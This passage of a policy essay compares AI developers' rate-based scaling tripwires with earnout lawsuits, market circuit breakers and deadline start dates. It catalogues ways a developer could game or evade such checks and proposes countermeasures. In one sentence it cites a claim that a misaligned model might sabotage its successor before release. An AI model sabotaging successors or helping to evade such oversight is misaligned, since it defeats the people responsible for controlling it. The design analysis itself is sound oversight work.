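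In an earnout, the buyer owes money if the business reaches its target, much as an AI developer must halt or add safeguards if its pace reaches the threshold. Both run the activity being measured, and both would save money if the figure came out slightly lower.

The seller in an earnout, however, wants the business to reach its target, so a buyer that slows the business down harms the seller. An AI developer that slows its research to stay below a threshold is doing what the public wants. Only some of the methods buyers use to avoid an earnout payment would therefore be gaming if an AI developer used them. Examples include moving results somewhere they don't count and delaying them past a deadline.

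### Lazard v. Qinetiq: a ban on intentional avoidance

The defence company Qinetiq bought Cyveillance, a cyber technology company, for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if revenue reached a certain level. The contract barred Qinetiq from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting the Earn-Out Payment". Revenue fell short, Qinetiq owed nothing more, and the sellers sued.

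In *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. Qinetiq North America Operations, LLC*, the sellers argued that Qinetiq, the buyer, broke the contract whenever it did something it knew would reduce the earnout. Strine (2015), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, rejected this argument. Qinetiq would have broken the contract only if it had acted at least partly to avoid the payment, and the trial judge had not found that motive for any of its decisions.

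During the negotiations, the sellers had also asked Qinetiq to supply enough capital and staff to reach the target, to bid for new contracts as Cyveillance had in the past, and not to divert business to any other entity. Qinetiq refused all three requests. Delaware law adds a duty of good faith to every contract, but the court would not use it to give the sellers protections they had failed to get in the negotiations.

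Under a clause like Qinetiq's, an AI developer could postpone a release knowing the delay would keep its reading below the threshold, provided that staying below the threshold was not one of its reasons. The developer could almost always give another reason, such as unfinished safety tests, a chip shortage or a rival's launch. An outsider would have to show that staying below the threshold was also a reason.

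### American Capital v. LPL: business that moves elsewhere

LPL, a provider of investment advice, bought a company called Concord and agreed to pay the seller more if Concord met revenue targets. According to TELFA (2014), an alliance of law firms, the contract had no terms on how LPL had to run the business afterwards. The seller complained that LPL had moved Concord's clients and opportunities to another LPL subsidiary (*Chancery Allows Claims for Post-Merger Earn-Out Iniquities and Inequities*, 2014) and had not adapted its computer systems in the way Concord needed to reach its targets (National Law Review).

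In February 2014 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim about the computers but let the claim about diversion proceed. According to JD Supra's summary, the duty of good faith barred LPL from diverting revenue in a way that reduced the payment, but did not require it to maximise revenue. The court ruled before any trial, so it decided only that such diversion would be a breach, not that LPL had done it.

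Compared with Lazard, the ruling suggests that a weak clause can protect sellers less than no clause at all. LPL's contract had no terms about its conduct, so the court could imply a ban on diversion. In Lazard, the court held the sellers to the wording of Qinetiq's contract because it already covered Qinetiq's conduct. A developer that publishes a narrow promise not to game its tripwire may similarly argue that its conduct fell outside the promise.

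An AI developer could do what LPL allegedly did by measuring only the pace of its released models while moving its fastest research into internal models, a subsidiary or a partner company. To prevent this, a policy could count every model that the developer, its affiliates and its contractors train. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to something similar when it bought the surgical robotics company Auris Health in 2019. Auris feared that J&J would favour its own surgical robot, Verb, so J&J offered to count Verb's sales towards the earnout's sales targets. Moving customers from Auris's robots to Verb would then not have reduced the total.

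### Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson: promised effort

J&J paid $3.4 billion for Auris and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, eight of them regulatory clearances and two of them sales targets. For the clearances, J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract defined as its usual practice for its own "priority medical device products". It also promised not to act with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment, and not to make decisions "taking into account the cost" of one. Vice Chancellor Will pointed out that the ban on considering cost, unlike the clause in Lazard, did not require intent.

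Within days of closing the purchase, J&J began a contest between Auris's main robot, iPlatform, and Verb. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to get a months-old prototype ready for seven operations, many of them harder than those Auris needed for its milestones. Both robots completed all seven, and J&J preferred iPlatform. J&J then merged the projects, although it expected this to delay the launch by a year, to 2024, after all the clearance deadlines. The chief executive asked why the combined project was worth less than the two separate ones. A colleague answered that its value improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", meaning the earnout. J&J shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

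Will ruled in September 2024 that J&J had broken its promises about iPlatform, and that the contest alone was enough to show it. She found no breach over Auris's other robot, Monarch, where J&J had cut some work and given priority to other work. She based damages on the chances of success that the two companies had estimated at the time of the sale, awarding 75 per cent of the $400 million payment for the first iPlatform milestone and 80 per cent of the $750 million for five others, a total of $900 million. Interest, and damages for a fraud concerning one Monarch milestone, brought the award to just over $1 billion.

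J&J appealed, arguing in part that the contract let it consider ten factors, including competition and profitability, when deciding how much effort to make. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, LeGrow (2026) held that J&J could use these factors to adjust its efforts within the standard for a priority device, but not to abandon that standard. Otherwise the word "priority" would have meant almost nothing. A developer's policy can have the same weakness if it promises thorough tests and then lists considerations that may affect the testing, such as cost or competition. The policy should say that none of these considerations can excuse a missed test.

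J&J won on the first milestone, which required a "510(k) premarket notification", a clearance for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After the sale, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that new surgical robots would have to use a different route, called De Novo. J&J's analysts expected this to add about 60 days, and Auris had allowed five spare months. Will had therefore ruled that good faith required J&J to pursue the new route. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the contract named only one kind of clearance and the FDA had warned Auris before the sale that it might not be available. The companies could have written "or any successor or alternative pathway" into the contract but didn't.

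The first milestone accounted for $300 million of the award, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The sellers kept the damages for the other five milestones because a robot cleared by the new route could have used the old one for later procedures. Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million and calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

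A tripwire that names one benchmark could fail in the same way when models approach the maximum score or the benchmark's owner stops updating it. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) reports a law firm's advice to allow for the chance, however remote, that a regulator will eliminate, replace or modify the approval named in a contract. The chance of such a change to an AI benchmark is not remote, so a policy should name a second metric or an outsider who will choose one. It should also specify what happens in the meantime, because a tripwire without a working metric never fires. One option is to treat the last valid reading as current, and to count the tripwire as crossed if no replacement is in place within, say, three months.

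The deadlines for Auris's milestones fell between 21 months and almost six years after the deal closed, so its sellers had to wait a long time to learn whether they would be paid. Neither J&J nor Qinetiq paid any of its earnout voluntarily. These cases are good evidence of how a buyer can avoid paying an earnout, but we can't infer much from them about how often that happens, because sellers have no reason to sue a buyer that pays in full.

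### Intent, cost or effect?

Suppose a developer's tripwire fires when three monthly readings in a row are above twice the baseline. The first two readings are 2.3 and 2.4 times the baseline. The developer then holds back a finished model for a month, so the third reading is 1.9 instead of 2.3 and the tripwire doesn't fire.

Under an intent test like Qinetiq's, the delay is a breach only if the developer made it at least partly to avoid the tripwire. This fairly protects a developer that found a serious bug, but it also protects one that knew exactly how the delay would affect the count and can give some other believable reason for it.

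The ban on considering cost in J&J's contract is stricter. A developer under a similar ban would break it if the people who chose the release date had weighed the expense of a halt, even if they had no plan to avoid one. The developer could promise that nobody who sets test dates, chooses metrics or judges the results will consider the cost of crossing the tripwire. This would address the pressure to clear models that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. But the promise is still about what people were thinking, and careful people can avoid writing that down.

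An effects test depends only on whether the delay lowered the reading, whatever the motive. In its simplest form it would be a bad rule for AI, because it would also forbid a developer from slowing its research. It works much better as a way to correct the reading than as a way to accuse the developer. The policy could count a finished model in the month the developer finished it, regardless of when the public gets to use it. The third reading would then go back up to 2.3 and the tripwire would fire, whether the developer delayed the release to fix a bug or to avoid the threshold.

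A reading can be corrected only if somebody can work out what it would otherwise have been. That is fairly easy for a finished model and nearly impossible for a research project the developer never started. It is probably best to correct automatically for a short list of known moves, such as delaying a release, changing a benchmark or moving work to an affiliate, and to rely on the ban on considering cost for everything else. A ban limited to intentional avoidance adds little to these two measures and, as Lazard suggests, may give the developer a defence.

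### Earnout terms as tripwire terms

Sellers can ask for several other protections, most of which have an equivalent for AI.

| Earnout term | How it works | Equivalent for a tripwire |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated payment | The payment rises with results instead of falling due all at once | Restrictions tighten as the pace rises |
| Carry-over | Results from one period count in another | Progress that misses one reading counts in an earlier or later one |
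| Acceleration | The whole earnout falls due if the buyer does something on a list | The tripwire counts as crossed if the developer skips a test or destroys records |
| Operating covenants | The buyer must run the business in an agreed way | The developer must keep up an agreed standard of testing |
| Fixed accounting rules | The contract says in advance how to count revenue and costs | The policy says which models, data and adjustments count |

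Graduated payments reduce the reward for a small manipulation. Suppose a buyer owes $10 million once revenue reaches $50 million, and it expects revenue of $50.1 million. It can avoid the whole payment by delaying $200,000 of sales. If the payment instead rises evenly from nothing at $40 million of revenue to $10 million at $60 million, the same delay saves only $100,000. Vice Chancellor Laster describes a real earnout of this kind, from the sale of a video monitoring business, which paid up to $6 million depending on recurring revenue.

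An AI developer could promise to cut the computing power it uses for research by 10 per cent for every 0.1 by which its pace exceeds 1.5 times the baseline, reaching a full halt at 2.5. A delay that lowered its reading from 2.05 to 1.95 would then reduce the cut from 55 to 45 per cent. With a single threshold at 2.0, the same delay would avoid a halt altogether. Some responses can't be scaled this way, however. Security still needs a fixed threshold, because a developer either has or has not protected a model's weights well enough to stop a capable thief.

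J&J's sales targets allowed a form of carry-over because they counted total sales up to a date. J&J would have owed $500 million if sales of its robots had reached $575 million by the end of 2022, and another $500 million if they had reached $1.65 billion by the end of 2024. A sale delayed from one year to the next would still have counted if it came before the deadline. The cumulative-sum method carries over AI progress in much the same way, but has no final deadline.

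Acceleration is the harshest of these terms and the easiest to apply, since nobody has to estimate the missing result. A developer would gain nothing by obstructing a test, because it would face the same response as if it had failed the test. But a strict version would have punished Anthropic for its harmless three-day overrun in 2024, so the clause would need a short grace period, available perhaps once a year.

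The covenants that Cyveillance's sellers wanted translate quite directly to AI testing. Enough capital and staff would become enough computing power and evaluators to test each model properly, and bidding "consistent with past practice" would become testing at least as thoroughly as last time. J&J's contract suggests a more demanding standard. Will judged J&J's efforts against its treatment of Velys, an orthopaedic robot that the company itself had identified as a comparable priority device. J&J had given the Velys team cash bonuses for quick clearances and had never made the robot compete for survival. But after writing off the Auris milestones, it dropped most of the bonuses linked to them.

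A developer could similarly promise its safety evaluators the same tools, computing power and skilled staff that it gives the team preparing its most important product. An outsider could check this by comparing the two budgets, without having to decide how much testing is enough. This may be the most useful term in these cases for AI, because weak testing is one of the easiest ways to get a low reading and one of the hardest to distinguish from honest error.

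Fixed accounting rules prevent arguments about what to include, but the 510(k) ruling shows the risk of defining them too narrowly. Policies need a precise definition and a rule for replacing it.

### Who could sue an AI developer?

The J&J case depended on internal messages and plans that the sellers could demand because they had a contract and a court to enforce it. The two sides produced more than 1.5 million documents and spent 78 days questioning witnesses before a ten-day trial. Some evidence was still missing because J&J's former chief executive had left automatic deletion on for his text messages. Will found this negligent but not deliberate.

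A scaling policy is usually a promise to the public, so there may be nobody with the right to sue over it or see the records. This is the most important difference between a tripwire and an earnout, and it matters most for tests of intent or cost, which outsiders can hardly apply without internal documents. Automatic corrections need less evidence, but somebody must still be able to check when the developer finished a model.

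California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted, fills part of the gap by letting the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. That is very little compared with the cost of a long halt or the $811 million. The law may not apply to a promise about pace, since OpenAI's fivefold test seems to appear only in its voluntary framework.

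A developer that wanted its promise to be enforceable could sign a contract with an outside evaluator, giving the evaluator access to records and requiring the developer to pay a set sum for each breach. The contract would have to state the sum in advance because a court could not easily calculate damages for a missed halt, whereas J&J's milestones already had payments attached.

Even so, damages might come too late. J&J began its contest between the robots in April 2019, and the court entered final judgment in January 2026. Auris's former shareholders lost little by waiting except the use of the money, but damages paid almost seven years later would not undo the risks of research that should have stopped. The evaluator would therefore also need the right to seek a court order while the research was under way.

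## What do trading halts show about behaviour close to a trigger?

When a trading halt is close, traders may hurry to sell before the exchange stops them, which pushes the market towards the trigger. By contrast, a buyer that wants to avoid an earnout payment tries to stay below the target, and a borrower tries to stay within its loan limit. An AI developer that expects a halt could react in either way.

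US exchanges have two kinds of automatic halt, known as circuit breakers. One stops trading in all stocks as soon as the market falls by a set percentage. The other pauses trading in a single stock, but only if the trigger condition lasts 15 seconds.

### One touch for the whole market

The market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

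Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, which puts the first threshold at 4,650. If the index touches 4,650 at 11 a.m., trading stops until 11:15, even if the index would have recovered a second later. If it drops only to 4,651 and stays there, trading continues all day.

South Korea adds a short duration condition. On 28 July 2026 its exchange halted trading after the main index had been down by over 8 per cent for more than one minute, as Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports. Even with this condition, halts are not rare. The exchange halted trading again the next day, for the eighth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

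The US breaker can probably do without a duration condition because one faulty price barely moves the index. If a mistaken trade halved the share price of a company that made up 5 per cent of the index, the index would fall by only 2.5 per cent. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the breaker permanent, records the industry's view that the price of a single traded product would be more vulnerable to temporary imbalances. A false alarm also stops trading for only 15 minutes. An AI developer's monthly reading is much noisier, and a needless halt would do the developer far more harm.

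The first US circuit breakers, from 1988, were triggered by a fall of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index. The lower threshold was 250 points, which was a 12 per cent fall at the time but only 4.5 per cent by July 1996, because share prices had risen so much. Regulators raised the threshold to 350 points, but the first halt, in October 1997, still came after a fall of only 4.5 per cent, and they then switched to percentages. An AI developer should be slower to make this kind of adjustment, because a tripwire that fires more often when ordinary progress speeds up may be working as intended.

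### Fifteen seconds for a single stock

The limit up-limit down rule for single stocks sets a price band around a reference price, which Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* defines as the average price of eligible trades over the past five minutes. In an example from the LULD Plan, the exchanges' website on the rule, a stock at $25.00 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25, and nobody can trade outside it. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, trading continues only if buyers take all the offers at that price, or sellers withdraw them, within the next 15 seconds. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can add another five.

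Suppose a fund mistakenly sells far too many shares and fills every bid down to $23.75. Other traders see a bargain and buy the rest within eight seconds, so the price recovers without a pause. If the selling had followed bad news about the company, offers at $23.75 would probably still be unfilled after 15 seconds, and the pause would begin. The Federal Register (2014) similarly distinguishes "more fundamental price moves" from erroneous trades or momentary gaps in liquidity.

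The five-minute average keeps one odd trade from moving the band much. With 99 trades at $25.00 and one at $24.00, the reference price would be $24.99. But the average also follows a steady fall. Suppose trades are evenly spread, the band moves continuously, and the price drops by 25 cents a minute for 20 minutes, from $25 to $20. The average of the last five minutes is about $20.63, and the lower limit is about $19.59, so the stock has lost a fifth of its value without reaching its limit. If the whole market fell that fast from the previous close, the market-wide breaker would stop trading after seven minutes.

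A rolling baseline for AI progress has the same weakness, as the example of progress speeding up by 40 per cent a year showed. A developer could still use one to detect sudden jumps if it also compared progress with fixed years.

The starting baseline also matters. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes studied a change in how exchanges set the day's first reference price for stocks that had not traded in the opening auction. Trading pauses were more than 75 per cent less frequent after the change.

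### Why a halt might speed up a fall

Economists call the rush towards a trigger the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model in which investors disagree about what a stock is worth. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism. Optimists borrow money to buy more shares, which is reasonably safe while they can sell at any time. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to sell shares to reduce their borrowing before it starts. The price must then fall far enough for pessimists to buy those shares.

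As a rough illustration, suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90. If optimists hold 90 per cent of the wealth, the price is normally about $99, but it has to fall to $90 at the moment of the halt. If each group holds half, the price falls only from $95 to $90. A halt can therefore cause a larger fall when pessimists hold less of the wealth. Investors anticipate this and sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely.

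Nobody in the model panics or misunderstands how the market works, so a rush can happen even when traders are rational. Without panic or misunderstanding, though, the model leaves out most of the problems that halts are supposed to solve. In the 2017 draft, the halt also lasts until the end of the trading period, which is more like the 20 per cent breaker than a 15-minute pause.

The model predicts that as the market nears the trigger, prices will become more volatile, sharp falls will become more likely, and people will trade more. The researchers tested this on every transaction from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures (agreements to buy or sell at a later date). Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that all three predictions broadly held, and that volatility rose faster the closer the market came to the trigger. This is good evidence that markets behave differently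 near a halt, but weaker evidence that the halt is the reason, because the market gets close to a 7 per cent fall only when the news is very bad, and bad news also makes prices volatile.

### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after its main index had fallen by 45 per cent the previous summer. A 5 per cent move would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day.

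On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the index had reached the second. On 7 January the first halt came 12 minutes after the market opened, and the index reached the second threshold about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker starting the next day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, compared these four days with the ten trading days before them. They found price jumps in 1.6 per cent of minutes with the breaker and 0.5 per cent without it. Jumps became more likely as the index fell towards the first threshold. In a period without a breaker when the index moved far enough to have triggered one, the distance to the threshold made no significant difference. That comparison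 is the best reason to attribute the extra jumps to the breaker, although the main result rests on only ten jumps.

The same study found no increase in volatility near the trigger, which seems to conflict with the US futures data. This may be partly because Jian and colleagues left jumps out of their volatility measure and calculated it over an hour, so it would have been slow to register a rush in the last few minutes.

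Other research on China's circuit breaker is also unfavourable. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that reached their own upper price limits during the collapse. By one measure, those limits pulled prices towards them six times as strongly when the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide trigger.

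China's thresholds were probably too tight for such a volatile market, as Hui Chen, who co-wrote the US study, argues. They were also very close together, so when trading resumed after a 5 per cent fall, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The US market-wide breaker did not trigger on 24 August 2015, because the S&P 500 fell by less than 6 per cent, but the single-stock rule paused hundreds of stocks and funds. The day is more useful as a warning about measurement than as a test of the magnet effect. Afterwards, the company that calculates the S&P 500 began using prices from all exchanges, and NYSE thinks this made the index more accurate in March 2020. The futures study includes August 2015, but its results are for the whole period from 2013 to 2020.

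In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days. The times and closing figures in the table come from NYSE's proposal to make the breaker permanent, in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). The lowest points come from the 2022 order.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
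|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that neither the 7 nor the 13 per cent threshold had acted as a magnet, because the market settled at levels unrelated to either. Where prices settled after a halt is weak evidence about the first threshold, because the magnet effect concerns how fast they move beforehand. A better argument for the group's conclusion is that the index fell by 6.1 per cent on 11 March and never reached 7.

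The working group also thought that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that they had done no apparent harm but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little or no earlier trading for comparison. Volatility usually declines after the opening, which could explain why prices became steadier after those halts. Before the market opened on the four days, people traded five to nine times as many shares as usual in a large fund that follows the index. They may have been hurrying to sell before a halt, or reacting to news about the pandemic.

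Other researchers disagree about the same four days. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, presented its study as evidence that the US breakers worked. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed but that the halts helped overall, partly because people bought the stocks that had fallen most. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had malfunctioned and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. The exchanges and their trade body have an interest in defending their rules, but the SEC's objections apply equally to anyone who blames the halts for the volatility.

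Evidence from price limits on single products is just as mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports that the prices of 345 Taiwanese stocks accelerated clearly towards their upper limits but only weakly towards their lower ones. A study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices near a limit tended to reverse. A magnet effect therefore seems to exist in some markets, and is probably strongest where thresholds are tight and halts are long.

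### Would an AI developer hurry?

Applying the magnet effect to AI is an inference from markets. Suppose a policy bars a developer from starting larger training runs after three high monthly readings in a row. After the first high reading, the developer has about two months to start a run it had planned for later in the year, and it has a strong reason to do so if the policy lets existing runs finish. It could also use that time to release a finished model early. Requiring only two high readings would leave it one month.

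The developer gains much less by hurrying if the halt also stops runs already under way. A policy should therefore apply the halt at least to every run begun after the first high reading. An early release is harder to undo, especially if the developer has let people download the model's weights.

AI developers also differ from traders in ways that make a rush less likely. A single trader can't stop the market from reaching the trigger by holding back. A developer with its own tripwire can often keep its reading below the threshold, so it may prefer to delay a release, much as borrowers stay just inside their limits. A trader can also sell in seconds, while a large training run takes months and needs chips arranged in advance. In the few weeks before a halt, a developer could probably bring forward only work that was nearly ready.

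Under a trigger shared by the whole industry, developers would be more like traders in a stock market. Suppose a government would halt large training runs everywhere once the average pace of five equally weighted developers exceeded twice the baseline, and all five are at 2.4 times the baseline. If one slows to 1.9, the average falls only to 2.3. That developer has given up progress without preventing the halt, and its rivals have had more time to start their runs. Coordinated limits of the kind Amodei has called for would need to address this problem.

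Secrecy makes a rush harder to detect. All traders can see how far the index is from the trigger, but a developer may know its own reading months before anyone else, as Anthropic did with the estimate just below two in its private Risk Report. A developer could act on such a reading before outsiders knew there was anything to watch for.

China's experience is also a reason to set the early-warning threshold well below the halt threshold. Suppose a developer's true pace is 2.0 and its monthly readings have a standard error of 0.4. If outside evaluators get access at 2.0 and a halt begins at 2.2, about 62 per cent of the readings that trigger access would also trigger the halt. With the halt at 3.0, only about 1 per cent would. The wider gap gives the evaluators time to work, but it also allows more acceleration before the halt, so the developer would need good safeguards in place by the time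 it reached the first threshold.

Chen and colleagues warn that data from before a circuit breaker existed can seriously understate how often it will fire, because traders had no halt to react to. Past data on AI progress have a similar limitation. A tripwire could fire more often than those data suggest if developers hurry, or less often if they hold back.

Exchanges must review their circuit breakers after any fall of more than 5 per cent, so they collect evidence on behaviour near the trigger even when no halt occurs. An AI developer could commit to a similar review whenever a reading came within, say, 0.3 of its threshold. The developer would list the training runs and releases it had brought forward or postponed since the previous reading, with their original dates, so that an outside evaluator could check whether it had started to rush or delay work.

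## When should the clock start?

A promise to act "within 30 days" is incomplete until it names the event that starts the 30 days. The choice of event matters because a developer that can bring forward a training run or delay a release can also move any deadline counted from it.

### One model, six possible start dates

Suppose a developer trains and releases a model in 2027. It must publish a risk analysis within 30 days, and it may not use the model for AI research for 60 days. The table shows when each period would end, depending on the start event.

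| Start event | Date | Analysis due | Ban ends | How the developer could move the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 January | 31 January | 2 March | Call the run an experiment, or keep training an older model |
| End of training | 1 April | 1 May | 31 May | Declare training finished early, or keep training |
| First internal use | 8 April | 8 May | 7 June | Call the use "testing" |
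| First evaluation | 15 April | 15 May | 14 June | Postpone it |
| Formal determination | 20 May | 19 June | 19 July | Take longer to decide |
| Public release | 1 August | 31 August | 30 September | Postpone it, or release to a few customers first |

The analysis could be due at the end of January or the end of August, depending on when the clock starts. A developer would usually want the clock to start late for a reporting deadline, which gives it more time, and early for a ban, which then ends sooner. If the 60 days ran from the start of training, the ban would end on 2 March, before there was a finished model to withhold. Reporting deadlines should therefore run from early events and bans from late ones, provided that the developer is also barred from using the model before the clock starts.

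A formal determination is the easiest event to postpone because it requires only a decision. The start of a large training run is harder to move because it ties up expensive chips, but developers can move it too. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic did this to improve safety and security, but the delay would also have postponed any deadline counted from the start of pretraining.

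Public release is usually too late to start the clock for a report or a test. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company's internal use of a model could pose unacceptable risks, and so could storing it, because someone might steal it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might try to sabotage its successor long before public release. The gap before release can also be long. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that Anthropic had already withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public for four months, and warns against delaying a release without also delaying development and internal use.

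Developers also gain a lot from a model during that gap. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, who wrote that early access to Astra had moved some of his team's plans forward by six months. He was promoting a new model, so he may have overstated the figure.

### Determinations and forecasts

Under Anthropic's policy, the 30-day deadline for analysing a significantly riskier internal model starts when the company determines that the model is significantly riskier. Anthropic sets no limit on how long that determination may take. If staff used a model for six weeks beforehand, for example, the analysis could appear 72 days after they first used it.

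The same policy contains a better start event. In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must always treat an internal model as significantly riskier if it is deploying the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. "Large-scale" is open to argument, but Anthropic could tell from its logs roughly when such research began and start the 30 days on that date.

It could also set an automatic latest start date. The 30 days would begin when Anthropic made its determination, or 30 days after first internal use if it had not decided either way by then. In the example, the clock would start no later than 8 May and the analysis would be due by 7 June. That is only 12 days sooner than under the present rule, but the deadline would stay the same even if Anthropic took until August to decide.

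Anthropic's other 30-day period runs backwards from the publication of a Risk Report. The report's coverage date, the day as of which it describes the company's models, must fall within that period. Anthropic added this rule in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to work very recent changes into a report at short notice. The rule discourages delay, because a company that publishes later must move the coverage date and update the report. However, Anthropic chooses both dates, so it could leave out the invented model, which staff first used on 8 April, by publishing on 7 May with a coverage date of 7 April. Announcing the coverage date in advance would prevent this.

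Notice is harder to delay under the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a general-purpose model meets the Act's compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training.

Suppose the invented model needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations, spread evenly over its 90 days of training. It passes the threshold on 23 January, so notice would be due by 6 February if only the actual crossing counted. But if the developer approved the training plan on 1 December, it knew then that the model would cross the threshold, so notice is due by 15 December, before training starts.

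A developer could still argue about when it knew, though a signed budget or a reservation of chips would usually settle that. Training the model in several stages wouldn't help the developer either, because the Act counts the model's cumulative compute. Anthropic's rate trigger also covers a doubling that the company expects, but the policy sets no deadline that runs from the day the company first expects one, though adding such a deadline would be simple. But a forecast of faster progress is much less certain than a forecast of compute, so it would be a better reason to require a notice than a halt.

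### Waiting periods

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law with a waiting period for new models. In the passage, which Häggström reproduces, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. The passage doesn't specify a start event, but Anthropic's own experimental 14-day wait starts "after training". Safety and security staff may use the model during that wait, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post.

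The end of training is a vague date. After pretraining, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning and other adjustments, and they may keep updating the model after release. Suppose pretraining of the invented model ends on 1 March and the remaining training ends on 1 April. If Anthropic counted 14 days from the end of pretraining, the wait would end on 15 March, and researchers could use the finished model on 1 April, the day it was ready.

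annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a more exact start. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, meaning a short code computed from the exact weights of one saved version of the model. It could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. A developer can't file the hash of a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet, and filing late only postpones its own use of the model. The auditor also has a record of the date. The hash covers only the weights, though, so a developer could still give an older model much better tools without a new wait.

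Under this proposal the developer may keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also pile up during the pause and take effect all at once afterwards.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is short if the purpose is to test the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, or twice as long. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent about three of them on active evaluation.

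Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would start the clock much later, at public release. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. In the invented timeline, the ban would last until 30 October, compared with 30 June if the 90 days ran from the end of training. Patel expects the leading companies to release less and less of what they use internally, because preparing a public release slows their research. His rule would discourage this, since a model they withheld could not help them build the next one.

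A possible drawback is that a developer would have a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready. Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use in building its successor. This is convincing for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, but less so for misuse, because a company has much more control over which employees use a model than over who uses a public product. If the main worry is bioweapons, a company might safely use in-house a model that it should not release.

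### How much time would a wait buy?

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports the group's estimates for both lengths of wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the group's latest model to estimate how long each wait would delay superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
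|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delay can be longer than the wait because each model arrives later and so starts helping with its successor later. Gould and Bostock estimate that the delay is more than twice the wait, but a 60-day wait still adds only about four months because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind. These delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing down.

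Häggström gets 84 days for Anthropic's experiment by assuming six more generations of models, with a 14-day wait for each. That is more than twice the modelled 37 days, partly because he generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

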